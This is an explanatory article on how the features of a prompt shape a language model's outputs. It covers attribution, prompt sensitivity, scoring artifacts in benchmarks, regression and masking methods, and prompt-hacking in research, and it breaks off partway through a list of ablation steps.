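# Explaining how prompts produce outputs in language models: methods, evidence and limits

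## What it means to explain an output by its prompt

A language model is a computer program that continues text. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces an output. In a commercial chatbot, the prompt usually includes the operator's instructions, any attached documents and the earlier turns of the conversation, as well as the user's latest question. Explaining an output by its prompt means identifying which features of the prompt made that output more or less likely, and by how much. A feature can be a single word, a sentence, a layout or a topic.

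Explaining an output by its prompt is a problem in explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand the outputs of machine-learning systems. Researchers first developed the field's methods on systems that return a single label or number, such as a diagnosis. Language models are harder to explain because they return text, and the same prompt can produce different text each time.

### The model as a conditional distribution

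Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which comes from a much-quoted scene in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A character answers the telephone at the Krusty Krab, a restaurant, and replies, "No, this is Patrick." The prompt has eight tokens: "Is", " this", " the", " Kr", "usty", " Kr", "ab" and "?". From these, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5) comes next. In the post's example, "No" had the highest probability, about 36 percent.

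A longer response takes repeated steps. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the result. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, accordingly treat a model as a conditional distribution p(y | x), the probability of a response y given a prompt x. For a response with tokens z₁ to zₙ it is a product:

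p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Suppose "No" has probability 0.36 and each of the five remaining tokens in "No, this is Patrick." has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it. The whole sentence then has probability 0.36 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.21. Over hundreds of tokens, such products become extremely small, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probability of "No" is −1.02, each later token adds about −0.105, and the total is −1.55. A log-probability near zero means the response was almost certain.

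The formula works for any response, including one that the model never produced. Oyama and colleagues fix the response in advance and compute its log-probability with and without the prompt. For example, they compute the log-probability of "The capital is Tokyo." after "What is the capital of Japan?" and again with nothing before it. The difference, log p(y | x) − log p(y), measures how much the prompt as a whole raised the probability of the response. Many methods for explaining outputs can be seen as attempts to divide such a difference among the parts of the prompt.

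To generate text, the software has to pick tokens. The network gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, its logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the version with a temperature T:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering the temperature (T) favours more likely tokens. If one token is twice as likely as another at T = 1, it is four times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes them as adjustments to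 the model's probability distribution, so the distribution from which the software draws each token depends on the settings as well as on the model.

Varied responses are therefore part of the design, but some variation remains even at temperature zero, where there should be none. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model at temperature zero included 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order gives slightly different sums. After Thinking Machines substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000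 completions were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities in four models and found that run-to-run variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1.

This limits what an explanation of a single response can claim. "No" was the most likely first token, at 36 percent, but nearly two in three responses would have begun with a different one. The prompt can explain that probability but not which token was drawn.

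### Three meanings of "why did it say that?"

Someone who asks why a model answered "No, this is Patrick" may want to know which features of the prompt caused the answer, perhaps the restaurant's name. They may instead want to know which computation inside the network produced it, or which training texts taught the model this exchange. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution. It points out that researchers in all three areas use the same techniques, such as removing something and measuring what changes, but apply them to different objects.

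These answers are compatible, because the name in the prompt, a group of neurons that respond to the name, and a thousand web pages quoting the scene could all contribute to the same output. They differ greatly in how hard they are to check. An experimenter can change a prompt and run the model again in seconds, but directly testing the influence of a training text means retraining the model without it. Research on prompts is about which features of the prompt affect the output, and it covers internal computation or training data only where they bear on that question.

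A narrow reading of the question also limits what an explanation claims. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) score prompt tokens using only the model's probabilities, and they state that their method is not meant to describe the model's decision process. The scores describe the distribution p(y | x) and how it would change with a different prompt.

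### One prompt or many, from outside or inside

An explanation can concern one prompt or a whole population of them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes, for machine learning in general, local explanations, which cover an individual prediction, from global explanations, which cover behaviour across a dataset. "The name made 'Patrick' likely here" is local. "Quoting a famous line makes the model continue the quotation" is global, and it needs evidence from many quotations. Neither kind can replace the other, because a word that decides one response may have no effect in another prompt, and an average over many prompts can hide opposing effects.

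Researchers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access they can read its weights, internal activations and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. With black-box access they can only send prompts and read the outputs, and it matters whether those include token probabilities as well as text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents separate procedures for outputs with and without these probabilities, because many commercial services return only text. According to an error message quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models.

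A researcher who can't see a model's output probabilities has to estimate them by sampling, which takes many responses. Suppose that removing a word lowers the true rate of "No" from 36 to 30 percent. With 100 responses to each version of the prompt, the standard error of the measured difference is about 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,100 responses to each version, and that tests only one word. The researcher can't always reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 did not let users set it, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings.

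### What makes an explanation good

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. Anyone who knows the cartoon will find it plausible that the model answered "No" because it recognised the scene, but that explanation could be unfaithful. Perhaps this model begins its answers to most questions of the form "Is this the …?" with "No" because it cannot see where the user is. According to the paper, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

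Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" for this reason. In Sun's experiments on models' written reasoning, training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used. Researchers disagree about whether any test from outside the model can be enough.

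Some tests judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model's other outputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines counterfactual simulatability as the degree to which an explanation lets people infer the model's outputs on other inputs. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real case from the paper, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

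An explanation can be scored on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions for which a reader correctly infers the model's answer from the explanation, excluding questions where the explanation implies no answer. Generality measures how varied those related questions are, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question is of little use.

High precision may owe little to the explanation if the model's answers were easy to guess anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same comparison and divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

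normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the normalised gain is 0.25, a quarter of the 20-point improvement that was possible. A negative value means that the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

Simulatability and faithfulness are closely related, but an explanation can have one without the other. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet no person can predict anything from them. The result of a simulatability test also depends on which related questions the experimenter picks. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing how much each weighs. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs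 to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which makes the question a test of the model's knowledge.

### Five choices behind every explanation

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing explanation methods, several of them widely used, differ in only three respects: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. They built more than 60 new methods by recombining these options. For language models, the researcher must also decide how to divide the prompt and how to test the explanation. The five choices are therefore the target, the units of the prompt, the replacement for a removed part, the rule for combining effects, and the test. The prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is short enough to show how each choice affects the explanation.

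The target is the property of the output to be explained, such as the log-probability of "No" or of the full sentence "No, this is Patrick." Suppose a researcher replaces the name in the prompt with that of a real restaurant, and the model now tends to answer "No, you have the wrong number." The probability of "No" barely changes, but the probability of the full original sentence falls sharply. The name therefore appears irrelevant if the target is "No" but decisive if the target is the full sentence. When a service returns only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the similarity between the new response and the original as the target. Some of these text-only targets gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task, so the choice of target does not always change the explanation much.

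The choice of unit matters because a model can often recover a damaged word. Removing "usty" from "Is this the Krusty Krab?" leaves "Is this the Kr Krab?", which may still be enough to evoke the cartoon. Removing one token at a time could therefore give each fragment of the name a low score even though the whole name matters a great deal. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* recommends switching such groups of tokens on and off together. For long documents, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first, then score phrases or words only within the highest-scoring sentences.

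Something must also stand in the removed part's place, even if it is only a gap. Deleting the name leaves "Is this the?", and any change in the output may come from the broken grammar. Putting in another restaurant keeps the grammar, but the researcher then learns the effect of this name compared with that one, and no longer the effect of having a name at all. Shilpika and colleagues avoid picking a substitute. They average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how probable the model finds it in that position given the rest of the prompt, and take the logarithm of a ratio:

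score of a token = log [ p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token averaged out) ]

When parts of a prompt work together, their scores depend on the rule for combining effects. Suppose a model answers "Patrick" only when both "Krusty" and "Krab" are present, and the target is 1 for that answer and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule, leave-one-out, scores each part by how much the target drops when only that part is removed. Each word then scores 1, for a total of 2, although the target rose only from 0 to 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses an abstract case of the same form to show that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the effect they explain. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the effect of adding a part over all the orders in which the parts could be added, and it gives each word one half. The Shapley value is better for dividing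 up the credit, while leave-one-out is better for finding out whether a word was necessary.

Finally, a researcher can test the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking that the target falls, or by keeping only those words and checking that it holds. Sun describes both checks as standard, but warns that such edits can produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives. For example, the bare phrase "Krusty Krab" is not a question, and a model might well respond by describing the restaurant. The name would then fail the second check while passing the first. Researchers also commonly compare the scores with the words that human readers mark as important, but that measures plausibility.

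Most people who use language models make none of these choices. They read the prompt, notice something that looks responsible and take it for the cause. Such a guess is a hypothesis that anyone with black-box access can test. Covert and colleagues trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. If the model is completing a memorised quotation, then the rewording "Have I reached the Krusty Krab?" should produce "Patrick" much less often than the original does. If the cartoon setting is what matters, the rewording should make little difference, but putting an invented restaurant name in the original sentence should eliminate "Patrick" almost entirely. Small changes of wording can shift a model's outputs for reasons unrelated to either guess, so the experimenter needs several rewordings and several invented names, with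 enough responses to each to tell a real difference from chance.

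## How outputs vary across prompts, and which features account for it

Anyone who rewords "Is this the Krusty Krab?" to find out what drives the answer first needs to know how much the output changes under rewordings that should make no difference. Researchers call this variation prompt sensitivity, and they measure it by holding a task fixed and changing only how the prompt presents it. The task is usually a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. Researchers may change the wording of the instruction, the labels on the answer options, the punctuation, or the order of any worked examples before the question.

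### Measuring the variation

The simplest measure is the spread, the best score minus the worst. It depends on only two of the prompts, and it can only grow as researchers try more of them, so many also report the standard deviation across all prompts. Neither figure shows whether a comparison between models would survive a change of prompt. For that, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, rank the models under each prompt and compute Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of prompts:

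ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two prompts. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking gives 0.8. The benchmark's overall figure is the average over all pairs of prompts.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several early measurements, from 2024, that found very large effects. Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions in an evaluation of 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Larger models did not reliably vary less across prompts. When Cao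 and colleagues tested the Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller change had large effects in newer models. Many benchmarks put a few worked examples before the question, with a separator between examples. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, and left the rest of the prompt alone. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, accuracy varied by 16 to 29 points in four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52 percent with a line break and 34 percent with an ampersand. When the researchers ranked models, they could make any of them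 come first by choosing the separator.

GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, from 79 percent with "@" as the separator to 33 percent with "?". This spread is misleading because most separators made much less difference. GPT-4o's mean across the 30 separators was 69 percent and its standard deviation 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The spread also varies with the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models had spreads of only 2 to 10 points.

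Su and colleagues also found that adding a line to the prompt that names the separator partly fixed the problem. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across separators from 30 to 58 percent. For other combinations of model and benchmark, the gain was as small as 1.5 points. The large gains suggest that the model had often failed to identify where one example ended and the next began.

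### How much of the variation comes from scoring

A score can fall because the model gave a worse answer, or because the scoring program missed a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. To separate these causes, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. A template is the fixed wording into which each question is inserted.

For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and ignores the text the model would have written. For open-ended questions, it typically extracts an answer by fixed rules or counts the words that the response shares with a reference answer. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with using a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and labels the response right or wrong.

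The difference was large for some models. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 percent, about what guessing among four options would achieve, to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Replacing the judge with a model from another company barely changed the results on this benchmark, and human annotators mostly agreed with the judge.

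Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation across templates and the share of questions on which at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The second figure comes from human annotators, who checked one model on 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation, conventional scoring | Correlation, model as judge | Questions where correctness changed |
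|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about long stories) | 0.40 or 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 12% |

For NarrativeQA, Hua and colleagues describe a rise from 0.40 to 0.87, but the starting figure in their results table is 0.59. The improvement is large either way. MATH left almost no room for improvement because the conventional scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The problem on the other benchmarks was therefore crude matching, not automatic scoring in general.

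Under conventional scoring, the probabilities of the option labels did change with the template, and anyone trying to explain those probabilities would have to account for that. The mistake was to read the change as a difference in how many questions the model could answer. The same doubt may also apply to the separator results, since Su and colleagues used a standard evaluation program and do not report checking responses with a judge. Some of GPT-4o's 46-point spread may come from the program failing to recognise the model's answers.

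### What remains after better scoring

Some sensitivity to the template remains after the correction. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation between templates' rankings of the four open models was only 0.50 with the judge, lower than if two separate pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. Adding three commercial models raises it to 0.90, presumably because those models stay at the top under nearly every template. Someone choosing between similar models would still get different rankings from different templates.

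The last column of the table shows that correctness changed with the template on 27 percent of questions across all six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain the changes. They regard the 73 percent of questions with no change as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, where gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On MATH, the rankings hardly moved even though correctness changed on about a third of the questions. This cancelling does not help a person who asks a single question.

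Sadrieh measures the two kinds of variation separately. Global variation is the difference between templates in average score. Local variation is the difference between templates on the same question. Suppose template A produces a correct answer to question 1 and a wrong answer to question 2, and template B does the reverse. Both templates score 50 percent, so the global span, the gap between the best and worst averages, is zero. The local span, the average gap between the best and worst results on each question, is 1. Sadrieh combines them in an interaction fraction:

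interaction fraction = 1 − (global span / local span)

In the example, the fraction is 1 because everything depends on the combination of template and question. If template A were better on every question where the two differed, it would be 0. Across four models from two families, Sadrieh found an average of 54 percent, and more than 70 percent on some tasks. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. The figure needs some care because interaction includes haphazard changes from question to question as well as systematic ones. Still, a search for the best wording can disappoint, because more than half of the variation on individual questions would remain even if one knew which template was best on average.

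Local variation can make a very weak model look stable, because the variance is zero on any question the model gets wrong under every template. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance over "solvable" questions only, those that the model answers correctly under at least one template.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal any of this. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to reflect a real biological difference. At temperature zero, each model returned nearly identical lists in ten runs of the same prompt. Riasat then compared two wordings. Gemini's two lists had only 3 of 20 genes in common, GPT-5.2's had 17, and Claude's had all 20. (Riasat reports these as Jaccard similarities, the number of shared genes divided by the number that appear in either list: 0.08, 0.74 and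 1.00.)

The two wordings differed in meaning, however. One instruction was to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with the statistical evidence, while the other was to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst might well produce different lists from the two. Claude's perfect agreement is also not clearly a strength, since in an almost identical ranking task its list contained none of the genes in the reference list. Riasat's experiment does establish that ten matching runs do not show how much the result depends on the wording.

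Prompts can also push outputs in a consistent direction without changing the overall score, so measuring accuracy alone can miss their effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Some prompts emphasised one of these relations. When the prompt emphasised contradiction, Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy barely changed, from 85.8 to 86.4 percent, but the model identified 97 percent of contradictions, up from 81 percent, and became worse at recognising implications.

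### Why prompts with the same meaning diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why paraphrases lead to different outputs. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a new hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last of these. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, at the same layer, and let y be the token for the correct answer. If h₁ is close to h₀, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

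log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the numbers in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about such products, the size of the right-hand side can be no more than

‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The answer's log-probability can differ between the two prompts by at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. If either the gradient or the distance is tiny, the two prompts must give the answer almost the same probability. Suppose the gradient has length 0.05. At a distance of 1, the log-probability can change by at most 0.05, which changes the probability by about 5 percent. At a distance of 70, the log-probability can change by up to 3.5, which changes the probability by a factor of 33.

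Liu and Chu measured both quantities in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the product of the two from rising. By contrast, an image classifier they trained brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models do not cluster paraphrases this way, so paraphrases are not guaranteed to produce the same output.

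The argument explains why outputs can diverge, but not by how much. If the change in the hidden state is at right angles to the gradient, the product of their lengths can be very large while the probability stays the same. The tangent is also a good approximation only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. The contrast with the image classifier is imperfect because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's internal vectors to equal length before comparing them, while their formula for language models uses the raw difference. Part of the growth may therefore come from the vectors getting longer.

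Liu and Chu have evidence that the distance between the two hidden states matters. Within each family of models, those with a higher average ceiling were also more sensitive on an existing measure. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity. Among small edits to open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden state furthest in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, followed by spacing or punctuation errors, and synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typos to their splitting a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

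Sadrieh found an obstacle to making a model's answers more consistent across phrasings by training it on several phrasings of each question. Each phrasing pushes the model's weights up or down, and for 57 percent of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings of the same material pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the pushes then cancels part of what the model would have learned from each phrasing. When every weight was trainable, methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

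If prompts with the same meaning can have different effects, prompts with no apparent meaning can have familiar ones. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used a computer search to find strings of tokens that act like ordinary prompts. For "Describe the star formation process." the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They measured how alike two prompts are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

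KL = average of [ log p(response | original prompt) − log p(response | other prompt) ]

The divergence is an average over responses that the model generates from the original prompt, and it is zero when the two prompts produce identical distributions. The garbled prompt had a divergence of 4.4. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a hundred responses to the original and asked it to reconstruct the prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. When the search started from GPT-4's suggestions for 100 such prompts, the garbled versions it produced had a lower divergence than the suggestions in about 92 percent of cases.

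The search had an advantage because it optimised this measure directly, and many of the results keep a recognisable keyword, such as "stars" here. But the strange fragments still matter, since replacing tokens at random damaged the garbled prompts more than the originals. Many of the prompts also worked on models other than the one the search had targeted. In tests with 100 garbled prompts, GPT-4 as judge gave the top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. For the models in these tests, a human reader could not have told from a prompt which of its tokens affected the response.

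### Relating outputs to features of the prompt

To find out which features account for the variation, researchers can change many of them at once and fit a statistical model to the results. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) did this for the sum "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They put one of seven instructions, or none, before the sum, and included or omitted each of ten solved examples, five right (such as "1+1=2") and five wrong (such as "2+2=3"). They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 resulting prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

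Each prompt's score is the probability that the next token is "5", divided by the same probability when the prompt is "3+2=" alone. A score of 2 means that the additions doubled the probability. The regression equation is

yₖ = β₀ + β₁x₁ₖ + β₂x₂ₖ + … + β₁₇x₁₇ₖ + eₖ

where yₖ is the score of prompt k, each x is 1 if that prompt contains a particular component and 0 if it does not, and eₖ is the part of the score that the equation fails to explain. Each coefficient β estimates how much the score changes, on average, when a component is present.

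For Mistral-7B, the coefficient of "2+2=3" is −0.586. Half of the prompts contain this example, and every combination of the other components occurs equally often with and without it, so the coefficient is the difference between the average scores of the two halves. Mistral-7B gave "5" a probability of 0.38 after the bare sum, so a fall of 0.586 in the score is about 22 percentage points. The same wrong example lowered GPT-OSS-20B's probability by only about 3 points. Because the researchers decided which components to include, the coefficient measures a causal effect, but only as an average over these prompts and only for one sum.

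The components explained 72 percent of the variation in Mistral-7B's scores and 76 percent in GPT-OSS-20B's. But the equation mispredicts the score of the bare sum, the prompt with no components. That score is 1 by definition, while the equation predicts the intercept β₀, which was 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, this means a predicted probability of about 0.73 when the true value is 0.22. The effects of the components are evidently not simply additive. Lauziere and colleagues report that "2+2=3" lowers Mistral-7B's score by 36.5 percent from the baseline, but they use the fitted intercept as the baseline. Measured from the bare sum's true score of 1, the fall is 59 percent.

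Some coefficients look implausible. "Pretend you're a math expert." lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 3.06, while the false instruction "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." raised it slightly. The scoring method may partly explain this, as it did in the benchmark studies. It considers only whether the next token is "5", so a model that responds to the expert role by starting a sentence scores badly even if the sentence ends with the right answer.

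Regression can also divide the variation between larger parts of a prompt. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions and measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit came from the template and how much from the question. In nearly every model, the template accounted for much more. However, logits are raw scores, and adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a template could have a large effect on logits and little or none on the answer.

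A company that runs a chatbot has a slightly different problem. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, stays the same while users' questions vary, and the company wants to know what each word of those instructions does across all of them. Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, replace one word at a time with an underscore and generate new responses. They score the responses on some property, such as length or reading difficulty, and average the absolute change:

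importance of a word = average of | score with original prompt − score with word masked |

The method averages over several user inputs and several responses to each. In the system prompt "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python", "concisely" should probably have high importance for length and "Python" for topic. The method needs only black-box access and works with any property that a program can score.

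To test it, Hackmann and colleagues added instructions such as "Give a detailed answer" to system prompts. Instructions with a large total effect tended to contain at least one word of high importance. But the tests used only one user input per system prompt, so they provide little evidence of how well the averaging over inputs works. The formula also assigns importance to words that have no effect, because two responses to the same unmodified prompt usually differ in length at the temperature of 1 that the researchers used. If the standard deviation is 40 words, two random responses differ by about 45 words on average, so a word with no effect would receive an importance of about 45. Sampling more responses makes this figure more precise but does not bring it down to zero. Subtracting the average difference between unmodified responses would correct the error. Because the formula uses the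 absolute value, it also doesn't show whether a word made responses longer or shorter.

The underscore may have an effect of its own. Lauziere and colleagues included a lone underscore among their seven instructions, expecting it to be neutral. It had no detectable effect on Mistral-7B but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's probability of "5" by about 5 percentage points. The choice of replacement for a missing word matters even more when explaining a single response, which the next section covers.

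Regression and masking both require the researcher to choose a score in advance, so they miss changes that the score does not capture. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the outputs instead. Its method, Spotlight, searches many responses to each of two prompts for token patterns, which are sets of tokens that occur together much more often in one group than in the other. If "he" and "him" are far more common in the first group, a person can then read those responses to find out why. In one demonstration, changing a fictional doctor's surname in the prompt drastically altered how often the stories had male and female characters, an effect few people would have thought to measure beforehand.

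Such patterns are hard to tell from the random differences between any two groups of responses. Hedderich and colleagues tested several search techniques on texts into which they had inserted known differences. In one test, men made up half of the doctors in the first group of stories and a larger share in the second. A technique called Premise, which looks for patterns that allow the texts to be compressed, detected the difference when the larger share was 70 percent or more, but not when it was 60 percent. At 80 percent, it failed with 10 stories per group and succeeded with 50. The test counted any mention of a gendered pronoun as a success, so it did not penalise techniques for also reporting false patterns. In a harder test involving phrases of up to ten tokens, Premise achieved an F1 score of 0.37 out of 1. This score combines the share of reported patterns that are real with the share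 of real patterns found. The other techniques that could process the texts scored zero.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

These methods assume that the researcher reports every prompt, but people often try many prompts and keep the one that works. Meredith Ringel Morris calls this "prompt-hacking" in *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM). The name refers to p-hacking, the practice of analysing data in different ways until a result becomes statistically significant, which contributed to psychology's replication crisis.

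Morris describes three problems with how researchers test and report prompts. Researchers may write dozens or hundreds of prompts and not report how many failed. They may not check whether slight variations of the successful prompt change the result. Or they may not check whether the prompt works on other models, on later versions of the same model, or even on the same model a second time. They may do any of this without bad intent, and without realising it.

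The separator experiments show how large the distortion can be. Averaged over all 30 separators, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.7 percent on MMLU and Gemma-2-9B scored 43.4. With its best separator, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.2. Someone who tuned the prompt for Gemma and gave Qwen a typical one would report that Gemma led by more than 10 points, although it trailed by about 6 on average. Morris does not estimate how common prompt-hacking is, and calls for researchers to replicate important results to find out. Journals and conferences could also require authors to report the exact prompts, how they produced them, and which ones they discarded and why. Morris also raises the possibility of pre-registration, where researchers would publicly record their prompts before running the experiment.

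Disclosure would help with published research but not with ordinary use. Morris's larger argument is that prompting is a poor interface for everyone. When two people talk, they can ask each other what they mean, and a synonym or a stray comma rarely changes how they understand a request. Morris would like to replace prompts with menus, templates, direct editing of the output, and systems that ask users what they intend. Morris's evidence that wording matters dates from before researchers had separated real sensitivity from scoring errors. But the case for better interfaces does not depend only on that evidence, since users may struggle to express what they want even when the model is robust to paraphrase.

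Hedderich and colleagues cite 2023 research by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, which found that people without AI expertise often struggle with prompts because they overgeneralise from single examples. Suppose someone gets a bad answer, adds "be precise" to the prompt and gets a good one. If the model gives a good answer half the time whatever the wording, this sequence will occur in one attempt out of four, and the user will wrongly credit the added words. Running each version of the prompt ten times would usually expose the coincidence, but it would not show whether the words help with other questions. Sadrieh's results suggest that they often will not, and the user can only find out by trying both versions on a range of questions.

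## Scoring parts of a prompt by removing them

Someone who has one prompt and one response can find out which parts of the prompt mattered by taking parts out and measuring how the response changes. Researchers call each removal an ablation, and the number that each part receives at the end is its attribution score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the prompt into parts, such as words, sentences or documents.
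2. Choose a target, usually the log-probability of the original response.
3. Write ablated versions of the prompt, each with one or more parts missing.
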